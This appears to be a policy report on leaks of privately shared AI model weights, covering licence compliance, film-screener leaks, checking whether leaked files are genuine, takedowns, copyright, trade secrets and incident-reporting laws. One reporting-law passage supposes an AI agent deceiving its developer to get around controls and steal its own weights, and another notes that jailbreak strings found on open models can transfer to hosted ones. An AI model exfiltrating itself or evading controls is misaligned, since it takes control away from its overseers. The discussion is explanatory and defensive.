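Nobody has published figures on how often early-access customers break their contracts. The GPT-2 partnership is mildly encouraging. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, so no partner had put the weights online by then. But there were only four partners, some may never have received the weights, and OpenAI published the full model itself that November.

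There is much more evidence on models that anyone can download. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, studied what happens to a model's licence when programmers build the model into an application. They searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for Python programs that mentioned any of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models, then analysed the code to check that each program actually ran the model. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models.

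By one study's rules, 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's licence. Compliance was lowest for licences written specifically for AI models, which often restrict what people may do with the model. Only 0.4% of the projects using such models kept a licence of that kind, and nearly all the rest used a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything.

The 35.5% depends heavily on how Jewitt and colleagues define a breach. The rate was 3.2% under the European Commission's rules for comparing licences and 1.1% under the rules from an earlier study. Their own rules require an application to pass on the model's terms, a requirement the older rules mostly leave out. Many of these projects probably contain only code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, and a programmer who puts a permissive licence on such code may not mean to change the model's terms.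 The figure is therefore better evidence that programmers ignore model licences than that they deliberately break them. Jewitt and colleagues suggest convenience and limited awareness as causes, and calculate that choosing a different licence would fix 86.4% of the conflicts.

Licences also loosen when people adapt one model into another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found many models with more permissive licences than the models they were adapted from, even where this might violate the original terms. One example is Google's Gemma, whose terms require anyone who passes on a Gemma model, or a model made from it, to include Google's agreement and its list of banned uses.

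Some users ignore much more serious restrictions. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese military researchers had used Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms forbid military use. Meta could not cut off their access because it had published the weights.

A company that has negotiated a contract and has its own money at stake has far more reason to comply than a hobbyist who clicked through a web page. But the engineers who handle the file usually aren't the people who negotiated the contract. If programmers ignore a licence on a model's download page, they are unlikely to know the terms of a contract filed with the legal department. Giving everyone with access a one-page summary of the terms might prevent more careless leaks than adding ten pages to the contract.

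Recipients have also seen developers do little to enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that AI developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order for a breach of their terms of use. They saw perfect test cases in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people were using to make sexual images of others without consent, in breach of its licence. The San Francisco City Attorney sued website owners who misused models in this way, but the developers didn't.

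Mensch's joke about attribution, posted under the Miqu upload, probably didn't frighten anyone either, though Mistral may have been much harsher with its customer in private.

### Film preview copies

Film studios have been trying to control preview copies for longer than AI developers have been trying to control weights. Studios send copies called screeners to critics and award voters before a film is on sale, and earlier versions to contractors such as advertising firms. In 2003, Byers, Cranor and colleagues tried to find out where pirated films came from. For *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process*, they searched file-sharing networks for 312 popular films and examined 285 copies of 183 of them.

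The study attributed 77% of the film copies to industry insiders. A copy counted as an insider leak if, for example, it appeared before the film reached cinemas, contained a studio's markings, or had clearly come from a DVD not yet on sale. "Insiders" included projectionists and shop workers, and some of the early DVDs may have come from customers of shops that broke the release date. The 77% is also a share of leaks, so it doesn't show what proportion of insiders leaked anything.

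Only 35 of the copies (12%) had a visible watermark or other identifying text. Some leakers had probably removed the marks. One had tried to cut out the studio's text but missed a single frame. The low share therefore might not mean that marks discouraged people from leaking.

An employee of a Manhattan advertising firm gave a tape of the unfinished film *The Hulk* to a friend, who passed it to Kerry Gonzalez. Gonzalez blacked out the security tags in the corner of the picture and put the film online in June 2003, two weeks before its release. The studio reportedly identified the source from what remained of the tags, and the FBI traced Gonzalez through his internet provider. He pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement and faced up to three years in prison. The tags could identify only the copy's original recipient, so investigators needed other evidence to find the man who uploaded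 it.

The best-known case of a watermark identifying a recipient came a few months later. Carmine Caridi, an actor and long-standing member of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, received screeners to vote for the Oscars. For at least three years he sent nearly all of them, about 60 a year, to Russell Sprague, a man in Illinois, according to the US Department of Justice. When some of the films appeared online, investigators traced them to Caridi through a new type of watermark that was different on every tape.

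The agreement Caridi signed did not stop him from sharing his screeners, but the watermark identified him as the source. The Academy expelled him for breaking the agreement, as TV Technology's *Academy boots actor involved in screener controversy* reported. A court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. $300,000, the maximum for two films, according to Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004). A second judgment, for Columbia Pictures, brought the total to more than $600,000. Caridi said Sprague had put the films online without his knowledge, according to Rotten Tomatoes' *Former Academy Member Fined $600K* (2004). If so, he was close to a careless insider, because he knowingly broke the rules but didn't expect the films to spread and did nothing to hide where they came from.

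If Caridi's punishment had frightened other voters, leaks should have fallen soon afterwards. Andy Baio, who tracks the piracy of Oscar-nominated films, has counted how many leaked as screeners each year. These are some of his results, as reported by Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD*, TorrentFreak's *Oscars Screener Leaks Drop to All-Time Low* and TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*:

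| Year of the awards | Nominated films that leaked as screeners |
|---|---|
| 2003 and 2004 | 89% |
| 2007 | 29 films, the highest number |
| 2015 | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 films |
| 2021 | Under 10% |
| 2022 | 3 films |

The number of leaked screeners peaked three years after the case, so Caridi's example can't have had much immediate effect. It may have contributed to the later decline, but there are better explanations. In 2015, 34 of the 36 nominated films leaked in some form, mostly from sources other than screeners. Once films reached streaming services sooner, pirates could copy them from there in higher quality. TorrentFreak thought this had probably mattered much more than better protection.

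Arrests may have helped too. BBC's *How the Oscars became high season for film piracy* (2017) blamed most of that year's leaks on one anonymous group. TorrentFreak's *Are Pirated Movie Screeners Off Limits Since the EVO Bust?* later linked the disappearance of screener leaks partly to the arrest in Portugal of the suspected leader of another piracy group, EVO. If a few groups distribute most of the leaked copies, catching them could reduce leaks more than threatening thousands of voters.

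Tracing a leaked copy to its intended recipient didn't always identify who leaked it, either. Investigators traced a leaked screener of *The Hateful Eight* to Andrew Kosove, the co-head of a production company. He insisted he had never seen or touched the disc, according to TweakTown's *Dozens of unreleased and recent release movie screeners leak online*. Someone else could have taken it before it reached him.

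Some recipients are still careless after two decades of warnings. *‘Leaked’ Prerelease Films Were Shared on Vimeo by Industry Insiders* (Van der Sar, 2025) reports that several films that leaked in 2025 had been publicly viewable on the video site Vimeo for weeks or months because people in the industry had shared them there. Passwords would have prevented these leaks, whereas watermarks would only have identified whose copies they were.

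### How weights differ from films

Some of the differences favour AI developers. Studios mailed screeners to thousands of voters, while an early-access programme may have forty customers, so a developer can vet each one and talk to its administrators. Every voter also needed a watchable copy of the film, whereas most people who use a model don't need a readable copy of its weights.

Other differences make weights harder to protect than films. Fine-tuning can improve a model while damaging its watermark, whereas altering a film too much ruins it. Stolen films usually turn up in public because pirates want an audience, but a company that steals a model has no such reason to show it to anyone.

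The law also favours studios. Warner Bros. didn't have to prove what Caridi's leak had cost, because US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes. A developer couldn't claim these damages if courts decide that copyright doesn't cover weights. It would have to rely on its contract, which doesn't bind someone like Sprague or Gonzalez, who received the file from somebody else.

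The fall in screener leaks is an even worse guide to whether model weights will leak. Pirates stopped needing screeners because they could get the same films elsewhere, often on the day of release. Weights that a developer keeps private have no alternative source, so people who want them will keep looking for a recipient willing to share them.

### Access the developer can switch off

Henderson and Lemley found AI developers using only one penalty, account suspension, which works only when the developer hosts the model. Under OpenAI's services agreement, a customer gets a service for a fixed term, and OpenAI can suspend the account without going to court or proving a loss.

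In 2019, according to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI gave its GPT-2 partners the model under contract, a secure interface for generating text with the larger models, or both. Cornell's researchers were studying whether people believed text written by GPT-2, and an interface would have been enough for that. The Texas team was studying how further training affects the detection of GPT-2's text, which is easiest to do with the weights. A developer can sort today's customers by whether their work requires the weights, and will probably find that many don't need them.

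Revoking a licence is harder to enforce when the customer has the weights. California's AI Transparency Act says a developer must require its licensees to keep the feature that labels AI-generated content. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The developer can cut off an API customer by closing the account, but it can only send a letter to a customer with the weights and rely on that customer to comply.

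Revoking access doesn't undo what a customer has already done with the model. The developer also has to notice misuse before it can revoke access, whether the misuse is by a customer or by outsiders like those who reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview.

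## What can a developer do after the weights have leaked?

When a developer finds what looks like its model online, it first has to check whether the file is genuine. Then it can look for whoever leaked it, cut off their access, ask websites to remove the copies, notify the authorities if the law requires it, and try to limit the harm from copies it can't get removed. These jobs overlap because people keep downloading the file while the developer investigates.

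### Checking whether the file is genuine

Outsiders can establish little about an alleged leak. For example, files that appeared on Hugging Face around November 1, 2026 are supposedly numbat, an unfinished Anthropic model. They are probably fake, but the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The uploader, burner22, claims the copy dates from step 1.83 million of a training run of about 1.96 million steps. As evidence, burner22 points to a comment about an unreleased model called numbat in the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That code leaked in March 2026, so anyone who read it could have borrowed the name.

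burner22 also argues that the numbers in all 772 files are consistent with one another. Ordinary quantization software would produce equally consistent files from random numbers. The total size of 7.7 terabytes fits the claimed number of weights, but that proves little.

A forger may not need to upload that much data. The weights of *leviathan-19t*, a 9.5-terabyte model on Hugging Face, are all zeros. Hugging Face counts a model's weights from the labels at the start of each file, without reading the numbers, and it transfers identical blocks of data only once, so the creator could list a model with 19 trillion weights by sending a few hundred kilobytes. Anyone who opens the files will see the zeros, but a forger could instead repeat a block of plausible-looking random numbers and avoid nearly as much of the upload.

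Running numbat would be a better test, but few outsiders can try it because it would take at least 55 of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold the weights in memory. An easier test is to look at the embedding table, which gives each token a row of numbers. In a trained model, the rows for "Monday" and "Tuesday" should resemble each other. If they don't, the file is almost certainly junk. A resemblance doesn't prove the file is genuine, though, because a forger may have copied the table from a public model.

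Downloading a supposed leak is also risky, because a fake one would be a good way to spread malware. burner22 suggests loading numbat with a setting that runs code from the download page on the user's machine. Anyone examining a supposed leak should use an isolated computer and avoid running the supplied code.

The developer can check whether leaked files are its own model much more easily than outsiders can. Anthropic could probably tell from numbat's configuration file, which specifies 114 layers and 1,224 experts. If it never trained a model with that structure, the files aren't its model. If the structure matched one of its models, it could compare cryptographic hashes, and matching hashes would confirm an exact copy.

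A quantized copy has a different hash, so the developer has to compare the weights themselves. For a layer with 10 million weights, the correlation between the developer's weights and an unrelated model's would usually be within 0.001 of zero. With a copy quantized to 4 bits, using one scale for every 32 weights, the correlation would be about 0.995. If someone has reordered the units in a layer, the developer has to match them to the original units first. If the leaked model was unfinished, the developer also needs its own saved copy from about the same stage of training.

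The developer may still not want to announce what it finds. Confirming a leak tells everyone that the file is worth downloading. If the developer denies every fake, people may take its first refusal to comment as confirmation. A takedown request can also reveal that the file is real, since the developer has to claim ownership of it. Meta never clearly confirmed the LLaMA leak, but its requests to remove the files left little doubt.

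### Finding the source and cutting off access

If a mark in the leaked file points to one customer, the developer needs that customer's help to find out who copied it. The developer should first ask the customer to preserve its access logs, backups and affected machines. A frightened customer may otherwise wipe everything to contain the problem, which would destroy the evidence. The developer should also avoid explaining how it read the mark, because the person who leaked the file may be one of the people it is talking to.

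The developer can pause new downloads for every customer until it knows the source of the leak, with little disruption. It can also switch off copies on connected protected hardware by refusing to renew access, but that is a harder decision because 39 innocent customers might lose a system they depend on. It can only ask customers with readable copies to stop using them. The developer should also rule out a break-in before it sends anyone a replacement, or the hackers may get that copy too.

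A careless insider who uploaded the model out of enthusiasm may delete the upload when asked and say where else they sent the model. The developer would probably gain more by promising leniency for a quick, complete answer than by firing them immediately.

A determined insider is unlikely to come forward. US copyright law lets a copyright owner subpoena a website to identify an uploader without first filing a lawsuit. But the website may have only a throwaway email address and the IP address of a service that hides the user's location. The developer also needs a plausible claim to copyright in the weights, and it is uncertain whether it has one.

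### Two responses to a leak

Meta started asking websites to remove LLaMA on March 6, 2023, three days after the post on 4chan. In *Facebook’s Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, Al-Sibai cited Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as the source for these requests. Hugging Face complied. Later that month, GitHub took down llama-dl, Shawn Presser's tool for downloading the weights, after a complaint from Meta.

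The torrent kept working, so anyone who knew where to look could still get the model. The requests mainly affected people who would have used a copy on a familiar website but wouldn't bother with a torrent. The requests also showed businesses that Meta still claimed rights to the model, which probably discouraged some from building products on it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

Mistral left Miqu online. Mensch requested attribution by proposing an edit to the model's page, and most of the discussion under it was jokes and celebration. This angered one Hugging Face user, who called Miqu a stolen model and said a games company would have demanded its removal and might have sued. The user told the others to respect Mistral for letting the model stay up.

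Another user did ask for Miqu's removal, in a thread called *Ethical issue(s)*. The user argued that hosting the model would discourage companies from sharing their work. The replies were mostly hostile. One person said they were putting the model on a torrent, and another promised to upload it again if it disappeared. Someone else asked Hugging Face's staff to contact Mistral before removing anything, because the company didn't seem to mind.

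These threats aren't evidence of what would have happened, but they would have been easy to carry out. By leaving Miqu up, Mistral avoided a fight it would probably have lost and won some goodwill. Mensch could joke about the leak because the model was old and Mistral had better ones. A developer that lost control of its best model, or of a dangerous one, would have more reason to send takedown requests, even if they only reduced the number of people who got a copy.

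### How quickly removed models come back

The clearest examples of removed models reappearing are public releases that the developer withdrew. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and removed it within about a day, saying they had missed a required toxicity test. People who had already downloaded the weights re-uploaded them to Hugging Face almost immediately. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew the code and the largest version of VibeVoice, a speech model it had released the month before, because some people had used the model in ways Microsoft hadn't intended. Copies of that version soon reappeared too.

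These cases probably overstate how easily a leaked model would return to the same websites. Microsoft had released both models under permissive licences, so the new copies were legal and a website had no obvious reason to delete them. A website that knows a file is stolen may keep removing it. But the cases show that volunteers will save and repost a model as soon as they think it might disappear.

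Fast removal matters because everyone who downloads the complete model can repost it. Suppose, for illustration, that one downloader in a thousand would do so. If 100 people have a copy when the website removes it, the chance that at least one reposts it is about 10%. If 3,000 people have a copy, the chance is about 95%.

A developer may have more time to get a leaked model taken down if the model is large. At 100 megabits per second, someone could download the 41.4-gigabyte version of Miqu in 55 minutes, but numbat would take about 17 hours even at ten times that speed. A website that removed the files within two hours could therefore stop most people from getting a complete copy of a model that size, although anyone using a fast server in a data centre might already have one. numbat's page showed 5,846 downloads in a month, but the number of complete copies is probably far lower, because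 Hugging Face normally counts a download when someone fetches a small configuration file.

Websites could also make exact copies harder to repost. Hugging Face already recognises identical blocks of data to avoid transferring them twice, and could presumably use the same method to reject a known stolen file. Quantizing the model again would change nearly every block, so this check would stop careless reposts more reliably than deliberate ones.

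Even a large website may enforce its rules unevenly. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others online. In July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Finding a disguised leak among them would be difficult without the developer's help.

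### Whether copyright covers weights

Takedown requests in the United States usually rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A website that promptly removes a file after a valid complaint is generally protected from liability for hosting it, so most websites remove the file before any dispute is settled. The person complaining must believe in good faith that the use is unauthorised, and can be liable for knowingly misrepresenting the facts.

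The uploader can object by sending a counter-notice. The website must then restore the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner sues first. But the counter-notice must include the uploader's name and address and accept a court's jurisdiction, so an anonymous leaker has a strong reason not to send one. A doubtful copyright claim can therefore work well against the person who leaked the model, but less well against a hobbyist who wants a court to decide whether weights qualify for copyright.

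A developer's copyright claim to leaked weights is weak because US copyright protects only original human expression. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that hard work alone doesn't create copyright, so a developer can't base its claim on the hundreds of millions of dollars it spent. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a picture with a machine named as its sole author couldn't be copyrighted, because a work needs a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear Stephen Thaler's appeal in 2026.

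A developer could argue that copyright protects its weights because its staff selected the training data, designed the model and decided how to train it. It could also argue that weights are part of a computer program, which copyright can protect. But an optimisation procedure set the actual numbers according to how well they worked, and copyright doesn't cover a method or a purely functional result. For these reasons, Henderson and Lemley doubted that weights qualify for copyright.

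Two European rulings from November 2025 addressed whether weights contain other people's copyrighted works. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights weren't an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because they didn't store the pictures. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Neither ruling establishes that a developer owns copyright in its weights. A developer that relies on the Munich reasoning to argue that weights hold protected expression would also help people suing it over training data.

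The owner of a work that originates in the United States normally can't sue for copyright infringement until the US Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. A developer that applies only after receiving a counter-notice may not be able to sue in time. It could apply before delivering the weights to anyone, but it would risk an official refusal that future leakers could cite.

### Whether a leaked model is still a trade secret

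Trade-secret law fits private weights better than copyright does. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information can qualify as a trade secret if it is valuable because other people don't generally know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information doesn't need a human author. A developer can give customers copies under strict confidentiality terms and still treat the weights as secret, but terms as loose as those in LLaMA's licence would make it hard to defend that claim.

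Leaked weights may lose trade secret protection once the file spreads widely. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court considered a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court refused to keep treating the program as secret because so many websites had posted it, and lifted an order against one of the people who had republished it. The court allowed that a secret might survive a brief or obscure posting that few relevant people saw.

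A developer could use that exception if it got the file removed within an hour, but probably not if the file had been on a popular torrent for a week. Prompt takedown requests are useful even if some copies survive, because they help show that the developer was still trying to protect its secret. Mistral's casual public response to the Miqu leak would have made it harder for the company to claim later that the model was a trade secret.

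Even after the weights are no longer secret, the developer can seek damages from the leaker, and from the customer if the contract allows it. It can also keep secrets that the file doesn't reveal, such as the contents of the training data. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can order the seizure of a stolen copy without warning the holder. Seizure could work well if an engineer has the weights on one drive at home, but not after thousands of strangers have downloaded them.

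Criminal prosecution is another possibility when the theft is deliberate. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. The case didn't involve published weights, so the question of lost secrecy didn't arise. But it shows that prosecutors will pursue an insider who takes an AI company's files, at least when they find evidence that the insider planned to use them for a rival business.

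### When a leak must be reported

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both have reporting rules that mention the theft of weights, but neither requires a report solely because weights have leaked.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

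The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Read literally, it doesn't cover the theft of a model that could help someone attack a hospital tomorrow, because the theft hasn't yet injured anyone.

Other parts of the definition might apply. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which can mean more than $1 billion in property damage without any injuries. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. If an AI agent used such deception to steal its own weights, the developer might have to report it even if nobody was hurt. The developer wouldn't have that duty if an employee copied the same file to a drive.

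New York's original bill was much broader. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it would have required developers to report events, including theft and "inadvertent release" of weights, that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A careless leak could have had to be reported before it injured anyone. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate repealed and replaced that version.

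The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses California's condition of death or bodily injury. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The developer therefore can't delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. DWT puts the penalties for failing to report at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

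The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was injured. But the deadline applies to breaches that the model's involvement has led to. This wording fits a model that copies itself more clearly than it fits an employee who takes the file. A cautious developer would report a major leak of either kind.

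| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Must a leak have injured someone? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger | Yes, unless another part of the definition applies |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger | Yes, unless another part of the definition applies |
| EU code of practice | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | No |

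The two state laws put these duties on the developer. DWT notes that New York's rules don't treat a company as a frontier developer if it only licenses or hosts somebody else's model. If a bank's employee leaks the weights from the bank's machines and somebody gets hurt, the RAISE Act requires the developer, not the bank, to report it. This is another reason for developers to make customers promise to report leaks promptly. The developer would also have to learn about the injury and connect it to the leaked copy, which could be difficult if the person responsible ran the model at home.

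Both state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. LLaMA's training took about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, estimated by multiplying its 65 billion weights by the 1.4 trillion tokens in its training data and by the usual six calculations per weight and token. That is roughly 180 times below the threshold, so Meta wouldn't have had to report the LLaMA leak under these rules even if someone had died because of it.

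SB 53 does impose some duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased", but the word plausibly covers a model that only a few customers have. A developer whose plan promised strict controls could be in breach if it sent weights to customers without those controls, even if the leak injured nobody.

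The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how the developer manages it. A developer can decline to comment on a leak, but a false denial could be illegal if the model is dangerous enough. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law, so a developer can report a leak voluntarily without immediately making it public.

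Other reporting rules may set shorter deadlines. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. If a customer fine-tuned its copy on personal data and the leaked model can reproduce that data, European privacy law may require the customer to notify the regulator within 72 hours.

### Limiting the harm from copies that remain

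Once the file has spread, the developer can try to make it harder to use by asking companies that rent out computing equipment not to host the stolen copy. Relatively few of them have enough equipment to run a model as large as numbat is supposed to be, and numbat's page lists no company offering to run it. Such requests won't stop a government or a large competitor with its own chips.

The developer also has to protect the models it still controls. People with the weights can search much more efficiently for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards than they could through an API. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to defeat open models often also worked on ChatGPT and other hosted models. After a leak, a developer should therefore expect new attacks on its API, especially if the hosted model is closely related to the stolen one. The developer can run the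 same search itself and use the results to update its filters.

If the leaked model is good at finding security flaws, the people who maintain important software need to hear about the leak quickly. The developer could give them free access to the hosted version to help them find and repair flaws before attackers do. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies for this purpose. After a leak, attackers would no longer need the developer's permission to use the model, so the developer would have to let in many more defenders at once and accept some risk from the new users.

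For a less dangerous model, the simplest response may be to publish an official version. Users would get the correct files, documentation and safeguards that work by default, and would have less reason to trust an anonymous upload. Several people asked Mistral to do this with Miqu. The developer would give up whatever control it had left, so publishing makes sense only if it was already planning a release or nearly everyone who wants the model already has it.
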